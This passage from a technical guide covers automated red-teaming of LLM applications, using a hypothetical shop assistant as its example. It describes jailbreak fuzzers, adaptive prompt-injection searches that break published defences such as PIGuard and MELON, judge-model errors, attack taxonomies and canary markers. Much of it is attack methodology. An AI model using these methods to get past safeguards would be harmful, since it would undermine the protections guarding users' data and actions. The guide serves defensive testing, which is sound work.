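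Suppose the shop's fuzzer has selected among three seeds 20 times, with c = 0.5. The reward is the share of the ten starting situations in which the new email leaked order data.

| Seed | Times selected | Mean reward | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original email | 11 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| A version in another language | 7 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| A version inside a long complaint | 2 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

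The fuzzer picks the long complaint, even though it has the worst record, because two trials are too few to judge it by. If its next offspring fails in all ten situations, its mean reward falls to 0.07 and its score to 0.68, so the fuzzer next picks the original email, which scores 0.76. With c = 0.2, the fuzzer would have picked the original email straight away.

Yu and colleagues found that this score tends to concentrate on the descendants of one early success. Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. It arranges the templates as a family tree. Starting from the root, the fuzzer moves to the child with the highest score, then to that child's best child, until it reaches a template with no offspring. The authors made two changes to the standard method. At each step the fuzzer may stop early, with a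 fixed probability p, so that a good parent remains available after it has produced offspring. And success counts for less far down a family line:

reward = max(reward − α × path length, β).

The penalty α pushes the search towards other families, and the floor β ensures that every success still receives some reward. The fuzzer then updates the average reward of every ancestor on the path.

With 50,000 queries against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template succeeded on 60% of questions under MCTS-Explore, 55% under the upper-confidence-bound score, 37% under random selection and 29% when the fuzzer took the seeds in turn. The first two methods' lead over the others is convincing, but the difference between 60% and 55% is only five questions out of 100, which a second run might reverse. Later work casts more doubt on the tree search. When *TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it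 in its own fuzzer instead of a simpler learned rule, success against GPT-4o dropped from 98% to 72%. Using feedback to choose seeds clearly helps, but the best formula seems to depend on the target and the budget.

### Three fuzzers, 2023 to 2025

The table compares GPTFuzzer with two successors, PromptFuzz (Yu, Shao and colleagues, *PROMPTFUZZ*, 2024) and TurboFuzzLLM (Goel's team at Amazon Web Services).

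| | GPTFuzzer | PromptFuzz | TurboFuzzLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Harmful answers to 100 questions | A secret code, or a set phrase, from a model behind 150 defensive prompts | Harmful answers to 200 questions |
| Target | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| Query budget | 50,000 | 150,000 for each goal | 4,000 |
| Oracle | Classifier trained on labelled responses | Exact string match | Classifier from HarmBench, a public benchmark |
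| Baseline | Best human-written template, 20% | Best human-written prompt, 21% for the code and 19% for the phrase | GPTFuzzer, 28% |
| Result | 60% | 65% and 75% | 98% |
| What the result counts | Questions answered with the best single template | Defences broken by the best single prompt | Questions answered with any template |

Vendors have since replaced all of these models, so the results are useful mainly for what they say about the search methods.

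GPTFuzzer had little room to improve on human-written templates against ChatGPT, where one of them already worked on 99% of questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder. All 77 human-written templates failed on 46 questions, and the fuzzer was allowed up to 500 queries for each. Starting from the five best templates, it broke all 46 in an average of 22 queries. Starting from all 77, it broke 43 and needed 178 queries on average. Starting only from templates that had never worked on this model, it still broke 21. Good seeds save many queries, but an attack that has stopped working can still produce successful variants, which is a reason for the shop to keep its repaired findings in the pool.

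PromptFuzz tests prompt injection and uses part of its budget for a preparation stage before the main search. In this stage it applies every mutator to every seed, tries the results on a separate set of defences, and ranks the seeds and mutators. In the main search it favours the mutators with the best records and shows the rewriting model earlier successes as examples. It also drops any candidate that has already failed against too many defences to come close to the best so far.

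PromptFuzz improved the best single prompt enormously, but it added less to the share of defences broken by at least one prompt. The 80 human-written seeds had together already broken 75% of the defences protecting a code and 80% of those guarding against the phrase, and PromptFuzz raised these shares to 93% and 99%. It also made far more attempts than a single pass through the seeds would need, so the fairer comparison is with GPTFuzzer, which was adapted to the same task and given the same budget. GPTFuzzer broke 80% and 95%. PromptFuzz's main achievement was therefore to produce individual prompts that work against many defences, which matters most to an attacker with few attempts.

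TurboFuzzLLM works within a much smaller query limit. Testing every new template on all 200 questions would use up 4,000 queries after only about 20 templates. The fuzzer therefore tries the questions in random order and drops a template if the first 10% all fail, so a useless template uses 20 queries instead of 200. Removing this rule reduced success on GPT-4o from 98% to 31%, the largest effect of any component removed in the experiments.

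The fuzzer also learns which mutator suits which family of templates. It keeps a table with a value Q for each pair of original seed s and mutator m, and after each trial it applies the update

Q(s, m) ← (1 − α) Q(s, m) + α (r + γ × the highest Q in row s),

where r is the new template's success rate, α is 0.4 and γ is 0.1. The first part preserves most of the old value, and the second moves it towards the latest result. Some choices stay random so that neglected mutators get another chance. With entirely random choice of mutators, success fell to 75%.

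Goel and colleagues gave GPTFuzzer the same rewriting model, the same oracle and their general engineering improvements, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But GPTFuzzer's 28% is partly a result of the small query budget, since it reached 69% with 20,000 queries. TurboFuzzLLM's 98% is the share of questions it broke at some point during the search. It needed about 20 queries for each success, so only around 5% of individual attempts worked.

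### What automated search achieves on 2026 models

Newer models refuse more of a fuzzer's variants, which also weakens the search. If every variant fails, every mean reward is zero and the upper-confidence-bound rule picks the seed that has been tried least, so the fuzzer cycles through its pool without learning anything. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, describe this as sparse feedback and argue that a bigger budget does not solve it.

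NeuronFuzz measures the activity of a small set of internal units that respond to harmful requests and converts it into a continuous alarm score, so two variants that both end in refusal can still receive different rewards. The score is available before the model writes anything, so each trial also takes less computation. On five models with accessible weights, the fuzzer found jailbreaks in 76% to 100% of cases. Templates developed on these models succeeded 44% of the time on average against six proprietary models whose internals were not accessible, and the five best templates together succeeded 60% of the time.

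*RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 older jailbreak methods had an average success rate of 18.8% against four models. An automated search that built on those methods, limited to ten queries per request, succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 46 against Claude Sonnet 5 and 40 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. A human check of a sample of responses agreed closely with the judge model that scored them. A low success rate for published attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from new ones.

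Success rates look much lower in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested three Anthropic models with a tree-search attacker and with one-shot persuasion. Across both methods, 5.8% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1. These rates are not comparable with RedDarwin's, which count requests broken at any point within ten queries and come from different models and a different judge. The comparison between models within the study is more useful to the shop. Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and the least robust, and one-shot persuasion worked on it 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. A team that skipped retesting because the upgrade was minor would have missed this drop in robustness.

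### Oracles and their errors

A fuzzer runs its oracle thousands of times and keeps every prompt the oracle marks as a success, so false positives accumulate along with the real successes. GPTFuzzer compared five ways of recognising a jailbroken response, using 1,540 ChatGPT responses that people had labelled.

| Oracle | Jailbroken responses caught | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
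| Search for common refusal phrases | 34% | 8.8% | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT as judge | 88% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 8.2% | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| Small classifier trained for the task | 94% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

The refusal search counts any response without a stock refusal as a jailbreak, which makes it fast but unreliable. The moderation service did badly because it detects offensive content, and a plan for a crime can be written in polite language. The trained classifier performed best, but the test favoured it because its training data came from the same model and the same 77 templates as the test data, with only the questions differing. Its error rate could be higher on other models' replies to mutated templates.

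Even a small classifier error rate can let useless templates into the pool. In its tests with many questions, GPTFuzzer adds a template to the pool if it succeeds on at least one of 100 questions. If the classifier wrongly flags each harmless response with probability 2.7%, independently, a useless template has a 94% chance of getting in (1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because flat refusals are easy to classify. Still, a team should require more than one success or rerun each new template before adding it.

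Harmless framing around harmful text can also mislead judge models. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) used 596 human-labelled responses and added such framing while leaving the harmful text unchanged. This reversed the judge models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge. Much of the effect came from a single sentence of refusal placed in front. A classifier trained for the task changed its verdict at most 6.7% of the time, although an attacker with access to its weights could reverse 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Even when nobody is trying to deceive the judge, models often attach a warning to an answer and then give the answer anyway, so a fuzzer that uses a judge model would discard some of its real successes.

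The choice of oracle can even change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based oracle put the success rate of one jailbreak at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

The figures in *ATTCK-R* (2026) show that even a fairly accurate judge model's errors can inflate the measured success rate when attacks seldom succeed. Two doctoral students labelled conversations by hand, and the paper compares three judge models against those labels on 279 conversations, excluding unresolved cases. The best judge had an F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, of 86%. The other two scored 66% and 62%. The paper estimates a false positive rate of about 12% and a false negative rate of about 15%, and puts the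 resulting error in its success rates at about 2.5 percentage points. By the correction formula for judge errors, the bias stays that small only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%, where false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. With the same judge, a true rate of 5% would be measured as about 16%.

A judge consists of a model and the prompt that instructs it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) treats each combination as a separate judge and tests 37 models with five types of prompt. The shop therefore needs to recalibrate its judge after editing the prompt, just as it does after replacing the model.

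Success on some goals can be checked without judging meaning. PromptFuzz's oracle searches the output for the exact secret code or phrase, which is fast and repeatable. However, it would miss a code that the model spelled out with spaces, and it would count a refusal that quoted the phrase as a success. A check of tool calls or system state, such as the shop's, avoids these problems because it ignores the wording, but it covers only the outcomes that somebody has specified.

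### Scanners: garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

A team that doesn't want to build its own fuzzer can start with an open-source scanner. The simplest kind replays a library of known attacks and scores the responses, whereas a fuzzer uses each response to decide what to send next. Replay costs less and uses the same inputs each time, which makes it easy to compare two versions of an application. But it can find only the attacks in its library and the variations that the tool applies automatically. The distinction between scanners and fuzzers is now less clear because some scanners also include search methods.

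*garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool of that name, describes four components. Generators connect to the model under test, probes supply the attacks, detectors score the responses, and buffs alter the attacks before they are sent. Another module learns from successful probes to generate new attacks. In PyRIT, one language model writes the attacks and another evaluates the responses. In Promptfoo, plugins write attacks aimed at a particular weakness, and strategies determine how to deliver them.

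| Scanner | Maintained by | Source of attacks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Nvidia | Mainly a library of known attacks | Mainly string matching as of 2024 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | An attacker model | An evaluator model, with a choice of four scoring methods |
| promptfoo | Promptfoo | A model that is told about the application; some strategies revise failed attacks | A judge model |

The most useful independent comparison is *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), which covers garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. It found that all four had good test suites and frequent updates. Garak had the widest coverage of known jailbreaks, with more than 20 pairings of an attack and a scoring method, compared with nine for Giskard. PyRIT stood out for its flexibility. Users can read and change the instructions of both its models, the evaluator explains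 each verdict, and the tool includes a way to test the evaluator. The comparison is two years old and leaves out promptfoo.

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security firm NVISO, describes a small trial of promptfoo on a chatbot that could look up the weather, retrieve company documents and send email. The test user was allowed to use only the weather tool, but no code enforced this, and the application relied on the model to respect a note about the user's role. Promptfoo reported that 93.3% of its tests passed. A manual review found a successful attack that the judge model had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.7%. These percentages correspond to one and two successful attacks in 15 tests. With a strategy that revises failed attacks, the corrected pass rate was 73.3%, or four successful attacks. With only 15 tests, the increase from two to four could easily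 be chance.

The judge based at least one verdict on the assistant's claim to have fetched a document. A log of tool calls would have shown whether the assistant had fetched it.

Generic attack libraries can also miss the attacks most relevant to an application. Srivastava and colleagues point out that a banking chatbot should face attacks about banking, because its response to unrelated material may be poor evidence of its security. They propose separate success rates for attacks inside and outside the application's subject. For example, the shop's assistant might refuse every question about explosives because it only discusses orders. A scanner would then give it a high score without having tried to obtain any order history.

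### From a bare model to an application

GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM attack a model on its own and count an attack as successful if the model writes something harmful. Their results don't show whether an application's filters would have stopped the text or its permissions would have limited the damage. They also provide little evidence about attacks that try to trigger ordinary actions, such as sending an order history.

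PromptFuzz comes somewhat closer because its targets include defensive instructions. It also reports a manual test of six of its prompts on 20 popular language-model applications. One prompt extracted what appeared to be the hidden instructions from 13 of them. Only the applications' owners could confirm that the text was genuine, since a model can invent plausible instructions. Neither experiment tested a planted instruction that leads to a forbidden tool call.

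Two other fuzzers address that case. *AgentVigil* (2025) tests indirect injection without access to the application's internals, so its only feedback is whether each attack reached its goal. *AgentVigil* reports that existing fuzzing methods did not carry over directly, because the feedback is too sparse and the inputs have a different structure, and it introduces new mutators. *VeriGrey* (2026) uses more information, recording the sequence of tools that the application calls in each run. It uses those sequences to decide which attacks to keep for further mutation. One of its examples is a coding assistant that receives malicious text from an outside tool.

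At the shop, one email might make the assistant look up a second customer's order but stop before sending anything. An oracle that checks only for leaked data would give that email the same score as one the assistant ignored. The tool log shows that the first email got further, so it is worth mutating more. NeuronFuzz gets its finer feedback from the model's internal activity, which a company that rents its model cannot see. But the shop runs the code that calls the tools, so it can record those calls whichever model it uses.

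Testing the whole application costs much more per attempt. PromptFuzz's 150,000 queries cost about $30, or 0.02 cents each. The same search would cost $4,500 if a complete run of the support assistant cost three cents, and $750,000 at $5 a run. A budget of 4,000 runs, like TurboFuzzLLM's, would cost $120 at the lower price, which the shop could afford after every model upgrade. For an agent with expensive runs, abandoning weak candidates early would matter even more than it did in TurboFuzzLLM's tests.

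## Adaptive attackers and coverage: what a fixed test set misses

Fixed tests tend to overstate robustness because an attacker can study a repair and write a new attack. Two studies from 2025 attacked published defences with methods tuned to each one to measure how large this overstatement can be.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of incoming text, and fine-tuning on earlier attacks. The attacker could see the models' weights, the defence and the prompts, and used them to compute a string that, when added to a planted instruction, made the forbidden tool call more likely.

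The test used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a public set of injection scenarios. With no defence, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent, and fine-tuning cut the rate for Vicuna to 12%. The adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both agents.

Part of that increase comes from the computed strings themselves, which would also help against an undefended agent. To isolate the effect of adapting, Zhan's team compared strings computed with and without the defence in mind. Success rose from 22% to 61% against a filter for unnatural-looking text on the Llama agent, and from 8% to 54% against paraphrasing. With 100 cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 54% is not clearly above half, but the rise from 8% is too large to be chance. However, hardly any outsiders have this kind of access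 to a model that a company rents, and the study tested each defence alone.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to break each defence: computing strings from the model's internals, training an attacker model, running an automated search, or asking people to try.

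The search works much like a fuzzer. One model proposes new injections based on earlier attempts, and a second scores each from 1 to 10, so a near miss scores higher than a complete failure. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario, and when it attacked a detector it could see the detector's confidence score. The table shows some of its results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office, travel and banking tasks while a program checks whether planted instructions took effect. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. PromptGuard and PIGuard are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

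| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

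The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not be used to tell a good defence from a useless one. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the same model with no defence.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences such as Spotlighting add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, though the search's results vary a good deal from run to run. PIGuard held up best overall, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

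Successful attacks rarely needed the full 800 queries. Among the scenarios that the search broke on Gemini, the median was 13 queries with no defence and between 14 and 46 with the four defences in the table. Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. On another model, the search broke MELON in 76% of scenarios when given no information about it and in 95% when given a description of how it worked.

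The study also included a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the search, the search broke 69%, while every scenario was broken by at least one person. Hundreds of people working separately have an advantage over one run of a program, but the best individual who tried all 29 scenarios still broke 75%.

Nasr's team left out systems that fix their plan before reading any outside text, because in most scenarios an injection could not change what such a system does. The shop's recipient check is similarly resistant to injection, so an adaptive test of the shop should concentrate on ways to bypass the check, such as the link tool.

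### Attack success rate and coverage

An adaptive search measures how hard an application is to break. It may reveal little about how many different weaknesses the application has, because a search that finds a reliable trick tends to keep using it. Technique coverage measures this variety as the share of listed attack techniques for which at least one attack succeeded.

Suppose attacks on the shop's assistant fall into three classes. A determined tester who uses only one class at a time gets these results.

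| Class of attack | Scenarios that survive |
|---|---|
| Plain commands | 90% |
| Forged system notices | 80% |
| Instructions in another language | 30% |

If the testers try only plain commands and forged notices, they will report a worst case of 80%, when it is really 30%. In general, let R(c) be the share of scenarios that survive the best attacks in class c. If S is the set of classes tested and C is the set of all classes, then

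min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C,

with equality only if S includes a weakest class. A release gate set at 75% would pass this version of the assistant. The testers would also miss an improvement, because raising the foreign-language figure from 30% to 85% would leave their result unchanged.

Even a 30% survival rate may be too optimistic, since an attacker can switch between classes of attack. Commands and notices break 10% and 20% of the scenarios, and foreign-language instructions break 70%. If foreign-language instructions also break every scenario that the other two classes break, 30% of scenarios survive the combined attack. None survive if each scenario falls to only one class, because the three classes then cover all of them.

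*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes the argument about the weakest class and adds that a general search may not fully explore any one technique. It cites a Google test in which an attacker restricted to one technique broke more scenarios than an unrestricted attacker.

A controlled comparison in *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) shows that attack success and variety can diverge. ASPIRE is a red-teaming system that chooses what harm to attempt, where to plant the attack text and how to word it. It uses two language-model planners, one to explore untested possibilities and one to repeat and extend attacks that look promising. Each combination of harmful outcome, method and location that works at least once counts as one unique vulnerability.

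| Planner | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A team that chose its tool by success rate alone would pick exploit-only over explore-only and find 24 vulnerabilities to repair instead of 81.

These percentages are shares of tests, so they are not comparable with the shares of scenarios in the AgentDojo table above. They also depend on ASPIRE being free to choose its own goals. He and colleagues report that earlier tools, including the tool-call fuzzer VeriGrey, succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against current models. But those tools had to achieve a set goal during a set task, while ASPIRE also writes the user's request, so the gap is partly due to ASPIRE having an easier assignment.

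Coverage can also change which defence looks best. PIGuard lowered ASPIRE's success rate the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But according to Damianakis and Psounis, MELON removed 18.8% of the 96 unique vulnerabilities (18) and PIGuard removed 12.5% (12). A difference of six is too small to establish which defence is better, but it does show that success rate alone is not enough to rank them.

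### AutoPI and its list of techniques

ASPIRE generates some of its methods for each target, so its counts are hard to compare across applications. AutoPI instead uses a fixed list from PIATLAS, a taxonomy by the same two authors that classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text, not by where it arrives or what it is meant to achieve. PIATLAS divides a model's handling of text into a series of decisions, such as who wrote it and whether there is a reason to obey, and each class of attack targets one of them.

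| What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The command and its apparent priority | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source of the text (structural spoofing) | 5 | 14 |
| How readable the text is (obfuscation) | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply (social engineering) | 7 | 32 |
| The situation the model believes it is in (scenario framing) | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response (output coercion) | 3 | 18 |
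| Total | 34 | 132 |

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a fixed attack template, if one is available. In the explore phase, an attacker model writes a short injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, given the user's task, the harmful goal and the sub-technique's definition. In the exploit phase, a judge model reads the transcript of each failed attempt and writes a diagnosis, which the attacker model uses to write three new variants of the same sub-technique. AutoPI stops at the first success or after 529 attempts (1 + 132 + 3 × 132). A tester can instead skip the exploration and use up to 600 attempts to rework the template.

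AutoPI is given the user's request, the tool calls, the visible replies and whether each attempt succeeded. It has no access to the target's weights, hidden instructions or defences.

Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI on 949 AgentDojo scenarios and on IPI Arena, the open release of a benchmark from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. IPI Arena has 41 scenarios involving tools, coding and computer use, and some require the agent to carry out the attack and hide it from the user. The main target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that also served as AutoPI's attacker and judge.

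They compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers. PIMiner, which Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Agent Against Agent*, builds a library of strategies from earlier attacks. Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo uses a language model to revise its attacks in a loop. The table gives the AgentDojo results against Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates for PIMiner, CtH and the 529-attempt version of AutoPI are from runs with equal compute, while the coverage figures for the other attackers come from longer runs.

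| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 | GPU-seconds per attempt, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 5 | Not reported |
| AutoPI, explore only | 24.4% | 26 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, explore and exploit | 42.9% | 31 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, reworking the template | 68.2% | 20 | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 14.5 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | At least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, on three of the four task groups | 21 | 2.9 |

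CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the full AutoPI search but used ten fewer techniques, and more than 99% of its successes involved a claim of authority. AutoPI's two strategies show the same trade-off between success rate and variety. Each made 529 attempts. Reworking the template broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, and exploring the list broke 42.9% with 31.

The number of techniques found depends on how many successes are counted. In random samples of 98 successes per attacker, the full AutoPI search averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5, which is a narrower lead than 31 against 22.

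On IPI Arena, AutoPI broke 14 of the 41 scenarios, while PIMiner broke 16 and CtH broke 15. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner and CtH also used more techniques than AutoPI, because each of their injections combined several. So AutoPI leads in coverage only on the larger benchmark.

Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic hosts, was much harder to break. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke 5 each, and the fixed template alone broke 4. The paper puts AutoPI's advantage over its rivals at 20% to 50% more scenarios and 25% to 400% more classes of attack, but both ranges are based on four to six successes per attacker, which is too few to rank the attackers. It is clearer that hundreds of adaptive attempts per scenario broke few scenarios that the template had not already broken.

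AutoPI uses little compute per attempt, but its many attempts can be expensive. With the same compute, it gets 529 attempts per scenario, compared with 41 for CtH and 32 for PIMiner, and each attempt runs the whole target application. That many runs may be fine for an open model on the tester's own machines. If the shop pays three cents per run, though, 529 attempts cost about $16 per scenario in fees and 41 cost $1.23, so an attacker that needs fewer attempts may be cheaper even if its own computation costs more.

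### Search compared with trained attackers

Wang and colleagues argue that search has usually trailed reinforcement learning because it starts from scratch in each scenario, while a trained attacker keeps what it has learned. But training can take tens of thousands of queries, and the resulting attacker often does worse against a model it was not trained against.

PIMiner searches for new attacks using strategies that worked before. After attacking a set of scenarios, it sorts its successful attacks into strategy files that record which models and tasks each strategy suits and when it fails. In a new scenario, it retrieves the few most relevant files, then revises its attack over about ten attempts. On 21 IPI Arena scenarios not used to build these files, it succeeded in 16 against Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.2%), 13 against GPT-5.1 (61.9%) and 9 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (42.9%). The percentages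 are rough because there were so few scenarios.

The AutoPI experiments support this explanation only in part. Training gave CtH the highest success rate. But reworking a good template, with no memory from one scenario to the next, beat PIMiner 68.2% to 57.3%, even though PIMiner had built its library on AgentDojo against the same Qwen model. Many attempts from a strong template can evidently make up for a lack of memory. When Damianakis and Psounis reused the AgentDojo template on IPI Arena, where the template alone never succeeded, reworking it succeeded in fewer scenarios than exploring the list.

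Finer feedback also helps attackers. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) trained an attack generator on feedback about how far each attempt led the agent along a harmful sequence of tool calls. The generator succeeded 77.1% of the time on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, compared with 58.3% for the strongest other automatic method they tested.

### Objections to these tests

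Any list of techniques reflects human choices, and splitting one technique into five changes the score without changing the application. AutoPI also has a built-in advantage because it writes its attacks from the same list used to score them. To check for these problems, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label each successful text in three separate calls, with the attacker's identity withheld. They also measured how much the texts differed using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning that do not depend on the list. Over all AgentDojo scenarios, PIMiner's texts were as varied as AutoPI's under one embedding model and more varied under another. On the scenarios that the fixed template had failed to break, AutoPI's texts were more varied under both models.

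So the independent check only partly supports the claim of greater variety, and nobody has yet run AutoPI with a different taxonomy. Coverage is still useful for comparing attackers, or successive versions of one application, against the same list, but it doesn't show what share of all possible attacks a team has tried. Unlike ASPIRE, PIATLAS also leaves out where the planted text arrives. In one ASPIRE test, the text was in the title of a chat channel with no messages. A search that only rewords emails would never find that kind of weakness.

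Another objection is that AutoPI is given the user's request in advance, which a stranger writing to the shop would not have. The AutoPI paper calls this assumption deliberately permissive and says that its figures do not estimate the risk from real attackers. It makes the assumption because a strong attacker reveals weaknesses that remain after a model has learned to resist common templates. The assumption is more realistic than it sounds for a support inbox, because staff make much the same requests every morning. The shop can test how much it matters by rerunning each successful email with several different staff requests.

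The attack budgets are also large. Somebody who sent 529 hostile emails to one shop would probably attract attention, and Damianakis and Psounis accept that every failed attempt risks discovery. They therefore report success at each number of attempts, so that readers can choose the budget they consider realistic. Nasr and colleagues defend unrestricted budgets. They argue that the aim is to learn whether a defence works, and that a defence isn't secure if it fails after a day of rented computing.

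An attacker can also do most of the searching on other systems. After training on a related benchmark against other models, CtH broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B. The shop would have seen only one email, so a limit on repeated attempts, though still worth having, gives little protection against an attacker who has practised on similar systems.

### What to run and how to report it

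Besides its stored tests, the shop needs a scheduled search for new failures. It could start by listing five forbidden outcomes, such as leaking an order history or issuing an unapproved refund, and four places where a stranger can plant text. Pairing each outcome with each place gives 20 scenarios. Trying all 132 sub-techniques and one template in each scenario takes 2,660 runs, or about $80 at three cents a run, which the shop could afford every month.

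A new model, tool or defence also justifies running the exploit phase. At 529 attempts per scenario, this takes at most 10,580 runs, which cost about $317. At $5 a run they would cost $52,900, so a team with an expensive agent might try one example of each of the 34 techniques per scenario, for $3,400. Human testers should also attack the application periodically, with a full description of its defences, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. Some teams also use the new findings as training data.

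The monthly search should continue after its first success in a scenario. Stopping early saves money, but then which techniques get credit depends partly on the order in which the program tries them. An invented result for the shop might look like this.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and filters |
| Budget | 133 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, without stopping at a success |
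| Attacker's knowledge | The staff request, the tool log and the assistant's replies; no access to weights or hidden instructions |
| Attack success rate | 1 of 20 scenarios within 10 attempts; 3 of 20 within 133 |
| Techniques tried | All 34 in PIATLAS, through 132 sub-techniques |
| Technique coverage | 4 of 34 techniques, in 2 of 6 classes |
| Weakest class | Obfuscation, which broke 3 of 20 scenarios |
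| Goals the assistant can achieve when authorised | 18 of 20 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 47 of 50 |

The report separately lists the techniques tried because coverage counts only successes. A coverage of zero could mean that the assistant resisted every technique or that the testers tried hardly any.

Zhu and Yang point out that a weak agent may appear safe because it cannot complete the attacker's task. The row on authorised goals helps the shop check for this by recording what happens when the test copy receives each harmful goal as a legitimate instruction. If the assistant fails in two scenarios because it cannot operate the refund tool, its resistance to attack there is not evidence of security, and a more capable model may not have that protection.

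## Canary secrets: how they reveal leaks and how often they fail

Many attacks in the shop's suite try to make the assistant leak information, but a program cannot always recognise a leak. A customer's surname or a sentence about refunds may appear in a reply for a good reason. A canary removes that ambiguity because there is no legitimate reason to repeat it. Teams plant canaries in four kinds of places, and an alert means something different in each.

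| Where the team plants it | What the team watches | What an alert establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden instructions | Replies and outgoing tool calls | The marker got out, probably with some of the text around it |
| One user's session, or one document | Replies and messages to everybody else | Data crossed from one user to another |
| A place where an intruder would look for passwords, as a fake credential | Attempts to use the credential | Somebody found the credential and tried it |
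| Training or fine-tuning data | The trained model's output, or the probabilities it assigns | The model memorised the marked example |

### Length and chance matches

A marker must be long enough that the application will not produce it by accident. Many tools use random hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f), each of which has 16 possible values, or 4 bits. Eight characters give 32 bits (about 4.3 billion possible markers), and 16 characters give 64 bits (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹).

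Suppose the shop searches a million replies of 4,000 characters each for one marker. A reply of that length contains 3,993 overlapping stretches of eight characters, so a match could occur in about 4 billion places. If the replies were random hexadecimal text, the expected number of accidental matches would be

1,000,000 × 3,993 / 2³² ≈ 0.93.

For a 16-character marker it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both figures are upper bounds, because ordinary prose is full of spaces and the letters g to z, which cannot appear in a match.

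Eight characters are therefore enough for a single marker but not for one marker per customer. Searching every reply for the markers of 100,000 customers makes the expected number of matches 100,000 times higher. An eight-digit order number is also a string of eight hexadecimal characters, so it can match a marker by chance. A million replies that each quote one order number would produce about 23 false alarms. With 16-character markers, the upper bound on the expected number of matches for all 100,000 customers is 0.00002.

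### Markers in hidden instructions

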